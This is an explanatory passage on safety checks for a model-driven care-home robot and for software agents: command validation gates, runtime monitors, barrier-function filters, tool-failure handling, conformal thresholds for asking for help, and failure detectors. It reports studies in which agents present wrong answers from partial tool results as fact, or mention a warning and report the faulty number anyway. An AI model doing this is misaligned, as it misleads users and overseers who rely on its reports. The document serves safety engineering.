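Suppose the care-home robot is about to pick up a cup from a table when a chunk of 50 commands arrives (the figures here are illustrative). The header gives the time the picture was taken, the units, and the cup's position relative to the robot's base. Each command contains seven joint angles, a gripper opening, a grip force and a wheel speed. The robot runs six checks on the whole chunk before carrying out the first command, because stopping halfway through a bad movement may leave the arm in a worse position than never starting.

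| Gate | Example that fails | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and parseable | The message ends after 31 of the 50 commands | Reject and ask again |
| Right fields and types | A command has six joint angles instead of seven | Reject and ask again |
| Finite numbers, right units and reference frame | An elbow angle of 90, in degrees instead of radians | Reject and fall back |
| Within speed, force and workspace limits | The gripper would move at 3.5 m/s | Reject, take a new picture and ask again |
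| Possible from the present state | The first command assumes the arm is 20 cm from where it is | Reject, send the arm's real position and ask again |
| Permitted in this context | The arm would carry hot tea over a resident's lap | Reject, fall back and call staff |

After a rejection, the robot has up to half a second of commands left from the previous chunk. With a 200 ms delay, that is enough time to retry once. Retrying makes sense when the next answer is likely to differ, such as after the network cuts a message short. A units error usually comes from a mismatch between two programs and will recur, so the robot should go straight to the safe state for its current activity.

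The third gate is easy to get wrong. Dividing zero by zero gives "not a number" (NaN), and comparing NaN with any limit gives "false". The rule "reject the chunk if the speed is above 1.5" therefore lets NaN through, while the rule "accept the chunk only if the speed is between 0 and 1.5" stops it.

A range check catches only some unit errors. It rejects an elbow angle of 90 radians, which is more than 14 full turns. But if the model gives an angle of 2 degrees and the robot reads it as 2 radians, the elbow bends to 115 degrees, which is within its range. Mismatched reference frames cause similar errors. If the camera sits 5 cm to the left of the base's centre, and the robot treats a cup position measured from the camera as if it were measured from the base, the gripper closes 5 cm to one side of the cup. Naming the units and the frame in every message lets the robot check them directly.

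At the fourth gate, the robot has to check the changes between commands as well as each command. Two shoulder angles may both be allowed, but if they differ by 0.1 radians and are sent 20 ms apart, the shoulder turns at 5 radians per second. With the arm stretched out 0.7 m, the gripper moves at 3.5 m/s.

Tight limits also reject good chunks. The robot receives about 7,200 chunks an hour, so gates that wrongly reject 1% of them would reject about 72 good chunks an hour. The builders should test the gates on recorded chunks from successful tasks before letting the gates stop the robot.

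### A normal speed with too little room

A command can be within every fixed limit and still be unsafe in the robot's surroundings. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment in which two teams of the company's staff programmed four-legged robots to fetch beach balls. One team could use Anthropic's model Claude, which had written most of the team's control program. That team told its robot to walk forward at 1 m/s for five seconds, but the other team's table was less than 5 m away. The robot headed for the people at the table until the organiser grabbed it and switched it off. Nobody was hurt.

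Anthropic attributes the mistake to human arithmetic, so it isn't evidence that the model gave a bad command. A check at the fifth gate would have caught the error whether a person or the model made it. At one metre per second for five seconds, the robot would travel 5 m plus its stopping distance. The software could have compared that total with the clear distance ahead, which the robot's lidar could measure.

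People could do this check, but they may have little time for it. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report a follow-up in which Claude Opus 4.7 programmed the robot alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop and approved its commands. The model took under ten minutes in total on four tasks that both human teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team that had used Claude, though it still couldn't fetch the ball. When a model works that fast, software should do the arithmetic so that the person only has to judge whether the action makes sense.

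### Why silent repair can be worse than rejection

The review by Or lists five decisions about a proposed action: allow it, modify it, block it, use a fallback, or pass it to a person. Modifying the action can be tempting because the robot keeps working. The simplest modification is clipping, which replaces a value beyond a limit with that limit.

Suppose the elbow can turn to 2.9 radians (166 degrees) and the model sends 90 because it is using degrees. Clipping reduces this to 2.9, so the elbow bends 76 degrees too far. The clipped value also passes every later range check, which hides the fault. If the software fills in a missing grip force with zero, the robot drops the cup.

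Clipping can also change the direction of a movement. Suppose the gripper should pass a vase by moving forward at 40 cm/s and left at 10 cm/s, and the limit in each direction is 10 cm/s. Clipping each speed separately gives 10 cm/s in both directions, so the gripper moves 45 degrees left of straight ahead instead of 14. Dividing both speeds by four preserves the direction, but the arm then covers only a quarter of the distance, and the next command is correct only if the arm has covered the full distance.

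Software repairs have the same weakness. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested two ways to handle a suspicious count from a database, either withholding it or replacing it with a count calculated by a different route. On 216 tasks with kinds of fault that neither method was designed for, the repair method gave more correct answers than withholding (79 compared with 41), but also more wrong ones (102 compared with 53). It marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified, so a user couldn't have told them from correct ones.

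A small correction can be reasonable if the cause is known. If rounding produces a wheel speed of 1.501 m/s when the limit is 1.5, the robot can reduce it to 1.5, record the change, and repeat all the checks. The robot should reject an unexplained value far outside the limits.

### Forcing the output into a format

Constrained decoding prevents many format errors by restricting what a model can write. A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, and each step works like this:

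1. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token.
2. A separate program works out which tokens the required format allows at this point. After the label "wheel speed", for example, it might allow only digits.
3. The program sets the probability of every other token to zero, and the model's software chooses from the rest.

The method suits language models that plan tasks and VLA models that generate movements piece by piece. Models with an action expert, such as π0, don't need it because they output a fixed-size block of numbers.

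Constrained decoding handles most of what the first two gates check, but the robot still needs them because a reply can reach its length limit or be cut off in transit. A format can also restrict a value to a list, such as the rooms on one floor. But "0.5" and "1.5" are both valid speeds, and the format doesn't indicate which is safe beside a resident.

Forcing a model's output into a fixed format can hide a problem. If the model can't find the cup, its most likely answer might be a sentence reporting that. A format that allows only numbers rules out that sentence, so the model produces a movement instead. Designers should therefore include a "no action" reply in the format, with a field for the reason.

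Dip and colleagues tested a related measure, a strict list of the fields that an agent may use when it calls a tool. They gave agents documentation for nine public research databases in which they had changed the name of one filter. The agents reported a wrong count 89.8% of the time without protection, 28.6% with the strict list, and 21.0% with a simple check of each filter name against the database's own published list. Neither measure can detect a wrong filter inside a free-text search, because any text is valid there.

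### Switching to a fallback while it can still work

Some chunks will pass all six gates and still lead to danger as the robot moves. A runtime monitor watches a system as it runs and raises an alarm when the system breaks a stated condition. In designs that engineers call runtime assurance, the monitor can also take control away from an unverified component.

The Simplex design, from the 1990s, is the best-known example of such checks. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. An unverified controller does the work, a simpler verified controller serves as the fallback, and a monitor selects which one drives the machine. The monitor has to switch while the fallback can still keep the machine safe.

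Suppose the care-home robot drives towards a wall and the fallback simply brakes. Let *d* be the distance to the wall, *v* the speed, *a* the braking deceleration, and *A* the strongest acceleration that the unverified controller can command. Let *τ* be the longest time before the brakes can act, which includes the wait until the monitor's next check. The model may keep control only while

*d* > *vτ* + ½*Aτ*² + (*v* + *Aτ*)²/(2*a*).

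The first two terms are the distance the robot could travel before the brakes act if the model commands maximum acceleration. The last term is the braking distance from the higher speed it reaches.

For example, suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s, can accelerate at 1 m/s² and brakes at 2 m/s². The monitor checks every 100 ms and the brakes react in 50 ms, so *τ* is 150 ms. In that time the robot could travel 16 cm and reach 1.15 m/s, and it would then need another 33 cm to stop. The monitor must switch to braking when the wall is 49 cm away. A monitor that used only the braking distance from the current speed would wait until the wall was 25 cm away, and in the worst case the robot would hit it at almost 1 m/s.

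The condition doesn't depend on how the model works, so the designers can analyse the brakes without analysing the neural network, but they do have to state what else might move. A person walking towards the robot at 1 m/s covers 72 cm before it stops, which raises the switching distance to about 1.2 m.

The fallback can be a movement instead of a stop. When the robot holds hot tea over someone, the fallback is the stored retreat to the tray, and the monitor has to switch to it while the path back is still clear. If the monitor waits until something blocks the path, the robot may have no safe movement left.

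Nesti and colleagues built two working examples. In the first, a neural network balanced a rod on the end of a rotating arm. The monitor calculated an index that was 0 when the rod was perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback could recover. The monitor switched to the fallback at 1 and returned control to the network only below 0.1, a gap that prevents rapid switching back and forth. The researchers note that a guarantee requires predicting the next state, as the braking condition above does, but they left that step out because computing time was short and their estimate of the safe region was already cautious.

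The second example was a small rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it until a person acknowledged the stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 ms. When they doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack, the monitor limited the speed and the rover finished the course. The tests were a few runs in laboratory corridors, so they show that the design works but give no failure rate.

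The rover's monitor used lidar, while only the unverified part of the system used the camera. The monitor also discarded lidar readings from above 0.5 m, the rover's height. That makes sense for a low rover, but with the same setting the care-home robot could drive its arm into a tabletop.

### Adjusting a command with a barrier function

Simplex replaces the model's command completely. A control barrier function allows a smaller correction. The designer defines a number *h* that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit, and requires

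d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*.

The condition allows *h* to shrink, but it must shrink more slowly the closer it is to zero. If *h* is the distance to a safety zone around a wall, it shrinks at the robot's speed *v*, so the condition becomes *v* ≤ *αh*. With *α* = 1.3 per second, the robot may drive at up to 1.5 m/s when it is 1.15 m from the zone, 0.65 m/s at 0.5 m and 0.13 m/s at 0.1 m.

The designer has to choose *α* to suit the brakes. Following this limit requires a deceleration of *α* times the speed, which is at most 1.3 × 1.5 = 1.95 m/s², just within the 2 m/s² available. With *α* = 3, the robot would need 4.5 m/s² and would enter the safety zone even though the formula seems to rule it out.

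If the model's command meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter finds the closest command that does. In three dimensions, this can guide the gripper around an obstacle instead of stopping it.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds such a filter, called AEGIS, to π0.5. A vision-language model identifies the obstacle most likely to be in the way. Other software locates it with depth cameras and encloses it in an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere). A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and the filter uses the distance between the two as *h*. Each correction takes about 0.36 ms, under 2% of the control cycle.

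The researchers tested it in simulation on SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO tasks with objects placed near the target or in the arm's path. Each setting had 1,600 attempts, 400 of them on long tasks.

| Setting | Attempts without a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper moves but doesn't rotate | 18.7% → 77.9% | 50.9% → 68.1% |
| Gripper moves and rotates | 17.1% → 68.9% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
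| Long tasks only, gripper moves and rotates | 16.5% → 59.8% | 54.3% → 46.3% |

Avoiding collisions usually helped the robot finish, because it no longer knocked over things in front of its target, but the long tasks were an exception. Hu and colleagues observed that a correction can move the arm to positions that were rare in the model's training, such as unusually high ones, and that the model may then behave erratically. A filter can therefore make a whole task less reliable even though it makes each movement safer. They also tried AEGIS on a real arm but published those results only as a video, without success rates.

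AEGIS protects only the gripper, so the elbow can still hit something. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, extended the idea to the whole arm and any object it is holding, such as a cup. In SafeLIBERO simulations, their filter raised the share of attempts without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the robot completed more tasks than without it. About one attempt in eleven still included a collision. The researchers also ran the filter on a real arm with moving obstacles and people in the way.

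### When the picture of the world is wrong

These checks compare a command with a description of the world, and the main objection to them is that the description may be wrong. Hu and colleagues prove that AEGIS prevents gripper collisions, but the proof assumes that the software has found the right obstacle and enclosed all of it. Most of the remaining collisions happened because the software chose the wrong object, got its position wrong, or trimmed away part of the obstacle while cleaning up the depth data.

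Like the safety controller's limits, the checks cover only hazards that someone has written down. As Or notes, a barrier function can't establish whether the position estimate is valid, whether the site's rules permit the action, or whether the fallback is adequate.

Designers can allow for some errors in the description by accepting an action only if it is safe for every state the machine might plausibly be in. If the wall seems to be 80 cm away but the measurement may be off by 15 cm, the monitor should use 65 cm. At 1.5 m/s, the care-home robot needs 79 cm to stop and has to brake, but at 1 m/s it needs 49 cm and can continue. The robot therefore slows down when its information is poor. This works only if the designers know how large the error can be, and it doesn't help with a glass door that the lidar can't detect at all.

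Giving the monitor its own sensor, as on the rover, protects against errors in the model's camera. Designers can also write rules about harm instead of particular objects. For example, a limit on contact force protects a hand, a cat or a walking stick without the software having to recognise any of them.

Other hazards depend on what the objects are. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes earlier work that uses barrier functions for rules about these hazards as well as for collisions. Once the software has identified the drink and the person, it can express "keep hot drinks away from the space above people" in terms of distances. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes designs that pair a fast geometric filter with a slower loop that runs about once a second. In the slow loop, a vision-language model monitors the scene and a language model turns instructions into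 formal rules. At full speed, the care-home robot travels 1.5 m between checks, so the slow loop suits hazards that develop gradually. The loop can also make the same kinds of mistakes as the model it supervises.

These replies reduce the problem but don't remove it, since no list of hazards is complete. The filters are still worth having, because even with its errors, AEGIS cut the share of attempts with a collision from 83% to 31% when the gripper could move and rotate. But builders shouldn't present the mathematical guarantee as covering the whole robot.

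### When an agent's tool returns a bad answer

A software agent should put the answers it gets from tools through similar gates. Suppose it asks a care-home database which residents need thickened drinks. Three faults are easy to miss:

- The response has a success code, but the drink field contains "Record locked, try again later". The agent should accept only known drink types and treat any other text as an error.
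- The response lists 40 of the home's 60 residents because the service returns one page at a time. The agent should compare the number of records with the stated total and look for a further page.
- An update has renamed the field "drink" to "fluid type", so a program looking for the old name finds nothing. It should treat a missing field as "unknown", not as "no restrictions".

As in the study of invented answers described earlier, agents do better when a tool reports its failure explicitly. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), six models worked on 24 tasks while the researcher introduced faults. The models treated a tool's response as a problem in 91.3% of trials when it contained an explicit error, such as a message that a renamed setting was unknown, and in 58.8% when it contained a plausible but wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without an added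 fault, some of which contained ordinary errors, so the 58.8% probably overstates how often they noticed the wrong value. Telling the models to check each result made no clear difference.

Dip and colleagues sent misspelt or misnamed filters to 15 public research databases and found silent failures like those of the people-search service described earlier. Ten of the databases ignored at least one wrong name and returned the count for all records, which was up to 691 times too large. A service that rejects unknown filter names is less convenient but much safer for agents.

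Partial results are particularly dangerous. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks with real files and databases and introduced nine kinds of fault, for a total of 2,100 runs. Depending on the agent, 6 to 26% of runs ended in a wrong answer presented as fact. The table shows four of the faults.

| Fault | Correct | Wrong answer stated as fact | Admitted failure or gave no answer |
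|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up correctly, using only numbers from the tool, but reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

Retrying often doesn't help with faults such as out-of-date data. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder, 2026) found that retrying after timeouts raised the success rate of the weakest of five agents from as low as 30% to 100%. When the data was out of date, the same agent succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten, whatever the developers tried.

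Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor that combined a stronger language model with ordinary code. The code checked whether the numbers in the agent's answer appeared in the tool outputs, and recalculated simple totals. Wrong answers stated as fact fell from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% when tools returned partial results. An answer based on half a table agrees with everything the tool returned, so detecting the error requires outside information, such as the expected number of rows.

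### Withholding a value instead of adding a warning

Dip and colleagues get outside information by asking the same service extra questions. Suppose 40 residents live on the ground floor, and an agent asks how many of them need thickened drinks. The service ignores the drinks filter and returns 40. The checking software then asks how many don't need them, and the service returns 40 again. The two counts should add up to 40 but add up to 80, so at least one is wrong.

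What happens next matters more than might be expected. On faults that this check was designed to detect, agents built on seven open models gave these results:

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% |
| Warn the agent and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Withhold the value | 1.7% |

The agents often mentioned the warning and then reported the number anyway. Newer models had the same trouble. Without protection, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gave wrong answers in 59 to 89% of faulty runs, compared with at most 1.4% when the software withheld the value. When a failed check proves that a value is wrong, the code that runs the agent's tools, not the model, should therefore decide what to do with it.

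If a quarter of the runs contain a fault, protected agents answer fewer tasks than unprotected agents (67% versus 90%), but far fewer of their answers are wrong (3.3% versus 24.6%). This is clearly worthwhile for drink restrictions, since a nurse can look up the missing answers. The check also misses faults that affect all its questions consistently. On six new kinds of fault, tested without a language model, it reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

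### Reading back the result of an action

When an agent changes something, a success code shows only that the service reported success. After changing a resident's order from ordinary to thickened tea, for example, the agent should request the record in a separate call and check the resident's name, the drink and the version number.

To confirm a change, an agent must read the record from the system that will act on it. When an agent changes a restaurant order, for example, the ordering service may return a temporary copy of the agent's own request while the kitchen's system still has the old order. Some databases also take a few seconds to update every copy, so an old value immediately after a change doesn't prove that the change failed. The agent should wait for a set time, read the record again, and tell staff if the result is still unclear.

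Physical actions need a sensor to confirm them. The controller of a medicine cupboard may report "locked" because it sent the command, even though the door is slightly open and the bolt has missed its slot. A switch in the door frame can confirm that the bolt is in place. To confirm that it has put a cup on its tray, the care-home robot can check that the load on the tray has risen by about the weight of a cup before it opens the gripper fully and moves the arm away.

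## Stopping or asking for help when the system is uncertain

Designers have to decide which uncertainties justify interrupting someone, and how to measure them. Suppose a resident asks a care-home robot for "my cup", and there are two on the table. A chunk that fetches either cup would pass all six gates, because both movements are well formed and harmless. But the software may have picked one cup by a narrow margin, and a care worker in the same position would ask. If the robot asked about every cup, though, using it would be more trouble than fetching the tea by hand.

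### Three kinds of doubt

The right response depends on what the doubt is about.

| Doubt | Care-home robot | Software agent | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the scene | A reflection hides whether a cup is full | A database returns fewer records than usual | Look again |
| About its own ability | The gripper has slipped off the handle twice | No available tool can change the record | Stop |
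| About what the person wants | One request, two cups | Two residents called Mrs Smith | Ask |

A second look takes about a second and doesn't interrupt anyone, but it helps only if it differs from the first. Suppose the software misjudges whether a cup is full in 10% of pictures. If the errors were independent, two pictures would both mislead it only 1% of the time. But a reflection that misled the software in the first picture will also be in a second one taken from the same spot, so the second adds almost nothing. The robot should move its camera or use another sensor, for example by weighing the cup.

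If the gripper keeps slipping off a handle, another picture won't improve the grip, and the resident probably can't explain how to either. The robot should go to the safe state its designers chose for the activity, then call someone to do the job by hand.

No camera can settle which of two cups a resident prefers, so the robot has to ask.

One kind of doubt can turn into another. If the robot still can't see the cup clearly after looking from two angles, it has reached the limit of its ability and should stop. If it is holding hot tea over someone, it should finish the stored retreat before it looks again or asks anything.

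### Setting a threshold for asking

The probabilities a language model gives its options can be badly off. For example, a model might give 90% to answers that are right only 70% of the time. A system that asks for help only when the best option's probability is below, say, 80% would then act on those answers without asking.

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns such unreliable probabilities into a threshold with a known error rate, using test cases with known answers. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that plan in words, apparently for the first time. Their system, KnowNo, works like this:

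1. A language model reads the request and a description of the scene, and writes four possible next steps, such as "bring the blue cup". The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
2. The software labels the options A to E and asks the model which is correct. The model's probability for each letter becomes that option's score.
3. The software discards every option whose probability is below a threshold.
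4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The letters are there because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length, which would distort the comparison between options.

To find the threshold, the developers collect *N* calibration cases and label the right option in each. The error score of a case is one minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. For a target success rate of 1 − *ε*, they sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up.

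With 99 cases and a target of 85%, the position is (99 + 1) × 0.85 = 85. Suppose the 85th smallest error score is 0.72 (this and the probabilities below are illustrative). The software then keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28.

| Request | Probabilities of the five options | Options left | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring the blue cup" | 0.86, 0.08, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | One | Acts |
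| "Bring my cup" | 0.51, 0.37, 0.06, 0.04, 0.02 | Two | Asks "the blue one or the white one?" |
| "Bring the usual" | 0.26, 0.24, 0.20, 0.17, 0.13 | None | Asks an open question |

The robot would also act on a best option with a probability of only 0.60 if the runner-up had 0.25, because the right option rarely scored below 0.28 in the calibration cases.

The 85% comes from counting. The 99 known error scores leave 100 gaps before, between and after them. If the new case resembles the calibration cases, its error score is equally likely to fall into any gap. It therefore has an 85% chance of falling into one of the first 85, where the software always keeps the right option.

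This argument doesn't require a good model, but a poor one makes the robot ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their main model with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the letters D and E, the rate of correct plans stayed at 87%, while requests for help rose from 67% to 86% of trials.

### What the 85% covers

In the main test with a mobile robot, in an office kitchen, the robot chose an acceptable step in 87% of trials, against a target of 85%. When it never asked for help, the figure was 62%. But it completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of step and assumes that the arm can carry it out, so it addresses uncertainty about what the person wants but not about what the robot can do.

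A robot has more chances to make a mistake when a task involves several decisions. When a robot arm had to sort three toy foods by a person's tastes, the researchers calibrated the system on whole sequences of steps and scored each sequence by its weakest step. With a target of 75%, the arm planned 76% of trials correctly and asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler threshold, tuned to the same success rate, asked for help in every trial. The researchers had made the requests ambiguous on purpose, so a robot in a care home would probably ask fewer questions, but achieving a high success rate clearly means interrupting people more often.

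The 85% is also an average over all requests. If nine in ten requests are for cold drinks, the robot could meet the target by being right about 90% of those but only 40% of the requests for hot drinks. Calibrating separately for hot drinks would prevent this, though it requires more labelled cases.

The long-run success rate depends partly on which cases happen to be in the calibration set, especially when the set is small. For a target of 85%, the standard deviation between sets is about 3.6 percentage points with 99 cases and about 1.8 points with 400, the number Ren and colleagues used. They also made the threshold slightly stricter so that 99% of possible calibration sets would reach the target.

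The assumption most likely to fail is that new cases resemble the old ones. Suppose the developers calibrate in spring, and in December the home switches to mugs with similar pictures of reindeer. The model may now confuse mugs that it used to tell apart, and the software cannot signal that the 85% no longer applies. Recalibrating need not take long, since labelling 400 single-step cases took the researchers about an hour and a half.

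KnowNo also assumes that the person answers correctly. A resident with dementia might answer "yes" to "the blue one or the white one?". The robot should accept only an answer that picks one option, and repeat it back before moving.

*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) later applied conformal prediction to language-based planning for several robots. Other researchers have since used it to decide when a robot's movement is going wrong.

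### Reading a VLA model's internal signals

A VLA model such as π0 outputs movements rather than a list of options in words, so KnowNo's method doesn't apply directly. But each of the layers that compute those movements produces a long list of numbers, which other software can read while the robot works.

Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, found that when a vision-language-action (VLA) model is failing, the numbers in its last layer tend to fall into the same region, whatever the task. In one simulated run, the numbers entered this region when the robot dropped a pot. They trained a small network, with one or two layers, to turn these numbers into a failure score, using recorded runs labelled only as successes or failures. The detector adds less than 1 ms to each call.

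The alarm threshold changes over the course of a run. In one version of the detector, the score is cumulative, so it rises even when all is well, and the threshold has to rise with it. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from successful runs, so that a new successful run should have a probability of at most *α* of ever crossing it. The designer chooses *α*, which limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of failures.

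Gu and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well the scores separate failed runs from successful ones. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 50% is no better than a coin toss. On simulated tasks that the detector had not been trained on, SAFE averaged 78%. Scores based on the VLA models' own output probabilities reached 62% at best, so those probabilities are a weak guide to whether a model will succeed.

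Another approach is to have the model produce several chunks for the same picture and check how similar they are. This came closer to SAFE's accuracy in some tests, but π0 took about 1.5 times as long to compute ten chunks as to compute one, and a variant called π0-FAST took 2.2 times as long. The extra delay is a serious drawback for a robot that already acts on old pictures.

SAFE's training labels are crude. If a robot picks up a carrot properly and then misses the bowl, SAFE labels the good grasp as part of the failure too. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps these simple labels but trains the detector to give failed runs a higher peak score than successful ones. It also trains the detector to separate the scores before and after the sharpest jump in a failed run, which is usually close to when things went wrong.

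They compared this detector with a vision-language model that checked the robot's pictures for signs of failure. In simulation, their detector had a balanced accuracy of 84%, compared with 71% for the vision-language model. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't. The detector took 1 ms per step, while the vision-language model took 2.3 s, long enough for the care-home robot to drive about 3.5 m.

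Slower checks can still be useful between movements. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to check a plan before the robot starts and to compare pictures from before and after each subtask. On the team's own set of real-robot failures, the model judged 89% of plans and 77% of subtasks correctly. A check like this could detect that the care-home robot has put down the wrong cup, but only once the cup is on the table.

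### Detectors under changed conditions

A failure detector has the same weakness as KnowNo's threshold. Gu and colleagues calibrated SAFE on tasks from its training and tested it on new ones, where its cap on false alarms is not strictly guaranteed. Park and colleagues found that accuracy can drop sharply on new tasks. On a real arm handling cubes, one version of SAFE had a balanced accuracy of 99% on familiar tasks and 80% on new ones, while their own detector had 97% and 91%. Their detector reached 97% on new kitchen tasks but only 71% on new tasks in a difficult simulated benchmark.

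Besides new tasks, robots face cluttered rooms, fading light and differently phrased requests. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) prepare SAFE for such changes by adding distracting objects, changing the background or rewording the instruction. They then run the robot again and use the new recordings to train and calibrate the detector.

They measured the result with the F1 score, which combines the share of failures the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Each figure is an average over nine values of *α*, from 0.1 to 0.9.

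| Test under changed conditions | SAFE | SAFECAST | Always predict failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real robot | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST did better than SAFE in every row. But on the real robot with π0, a rule that called every run a failure would have scored higher than either, only because most of those runs did fail. Such a rule is useless in practice, since it would stop every task, but the comparison shows that these detectors are far from dependable outside the conditions they were built for. Rajaprakash and colleagues also state that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee, and that it may still fail under changes unlike the ones they rehearsed.

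A detector trained in simulation and calibrated on a small number of real runs did better than one trained and calibrated on those real runs alone, which is useful for builders with few robots.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA-FAIL* that a robot can succeed in an unfamiliar scene and can also fail in a familiar one because its plans keep changing. Stopping whenever conditions look unfamiliar would therefore interrupt some tasks the robot could complete and miss some failures. Their detector checks for both unfamiliar conditions and changing plans, and needs no recordings of failures. It measures how far the last layer's activations are from those for the training data, and compares consecutive chunks of planned actions where they overlap.

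The care-home robot, for example, discards the last 25 commands of each chunk, which cover the same half-second as the first 25 commands of the next chunk. If successive chunks take the gripper to the left of a vase, then to the right, then to the left again, the model has no settled plan. A single change of plan can be a sensible correction, so the detector averages the disagreement between overlapping commands over time and reacts only if it persists.

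On real robots, the overlap check worked better for some tasks and the distance measure for others, so neither was enough by itself. Combining them worked well on most tasks, but the results varied a good deal. On a scale similar to the F1 score, they ranged from 0.63 on a task with cups to 1.00 on a kitchen task with a different model. Real-time chunking, described earlier, would probably weaken the overlap check because it pulls each new chunk towards the old one.

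The two signs also suggest different responses. The robot can slow down and look again when an unfamiliar image makes it uncertain about the scene, but it should stop when its plans keep changing, because that casts doubt on its ability to do the task.

### Early alarms and accurate alarms

*REAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to raise an alarm before the robot carries out a risky movement. One part judges the current picture. A second part predicts how the scene will change if the robot carries out the proposed movement, then judges the predicted result in the same way. Either part can trigger the alarm. The system uses only the pictures and the proposed movement, so the builders don't need access to the VLA model's internal numbers, which a commercial provider might not offer.

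In simulated tests with the model OpenVLA, REAP had a balanced accuracy of 77% and raised the alarm on average a third of the way through a failed run. Another method, FIPER, was more accurate, at 81%, but its average alarm came about four-fifths of the way through. Both averages count a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run. The earlier warning is better when a robot is carrying a hot drink, because it still has time to put the cup down, but a designer might reasonably prefer fewer mistakes if the cup is empty.

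ActFovea, the monitor with fixed rules for old pictures, complements these detectors because it checks for one specific cause of trouble, while they check for signs that a task is going badly for any reason.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the care-home robot attempts 1,000 tasks and would fail at 2% of them. Its detector catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful tasks. These figures are illustrative.

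| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task would fail | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Task would succeed | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Of the 67 alarms, 49 are false, so a task that triggers an alarm has a 27% chance of failing, even though the detector sounds at least 90% accurate. Successful tasks are so common that false alarms on even a small share of them outnumber the failures.

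If the robot failed at 20% of its tasks, the same detector would raise 180 true alarms and 40 false ones, and staff would soon learn to trust it. So a detector's alarms become less trustworthy as the robot improves, even if the detector doesn't change.

Published results need adjusting for this. In the real-robot tests by Park and colleagues, more than a third of the runs failed. If their best result, a balanced accuracy of 97.2%, meant 97.2% on both failed and successful runs, the care home would get about 19 true alarms and 27 false ones in 1,000 tasks. They also averaged their results over false-alarm caps of 15%, 20% and 25%. A robot that reached the 15% cap would raise 147 false alarms in the same 1,000 tasks.

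Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed failures. If the false-alarm rate fell to 1% and the detection rate to 70%, there would be 14 true alarms and about 10 false ones, and the robot would miss six failures instead of two. The better choice depends on what the failures are.

### What a needless stop costs

The argument for stopping on any doubt is that a stop is usually reversible and an injury may not be. A stopped robot delays a nurse by a couple of minutes. Stopping can also prevent accidents that nobody wrote a rule for, because the detector doesn't need to identify what is going wrong.

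A rough calculation supports this for some tasks but not others. Suppose each stop takes two minutes of staff time, whether or not it was needed. Cleaning up after a dropped empty cup takes five minutes, and the manager would give up 2,000 minutes of staff time to prevent one scald (again illustrative). With a 27% chance of failure after an alarm, carrying on with an empty cup would take up an average of 0.27 × 5, or about 1.3 minutes, which is less than the stop. Carrying on with hot tea has an expected loss equivalent to about 540 minutes. Stopping the hot drink is worthwhile even when the chance of a scald is only one in a thousand, so a single threshold for both tasks would be wrong for at least one of them.

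This leaves out the harm that stopping can cause. Fortune (2025) reported that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some driverless taxis stopped in the middle of junctions and other drivers had to swerve around them. In the care home, a robot that stops too readily leaves people without drinks or blocks a doorway.

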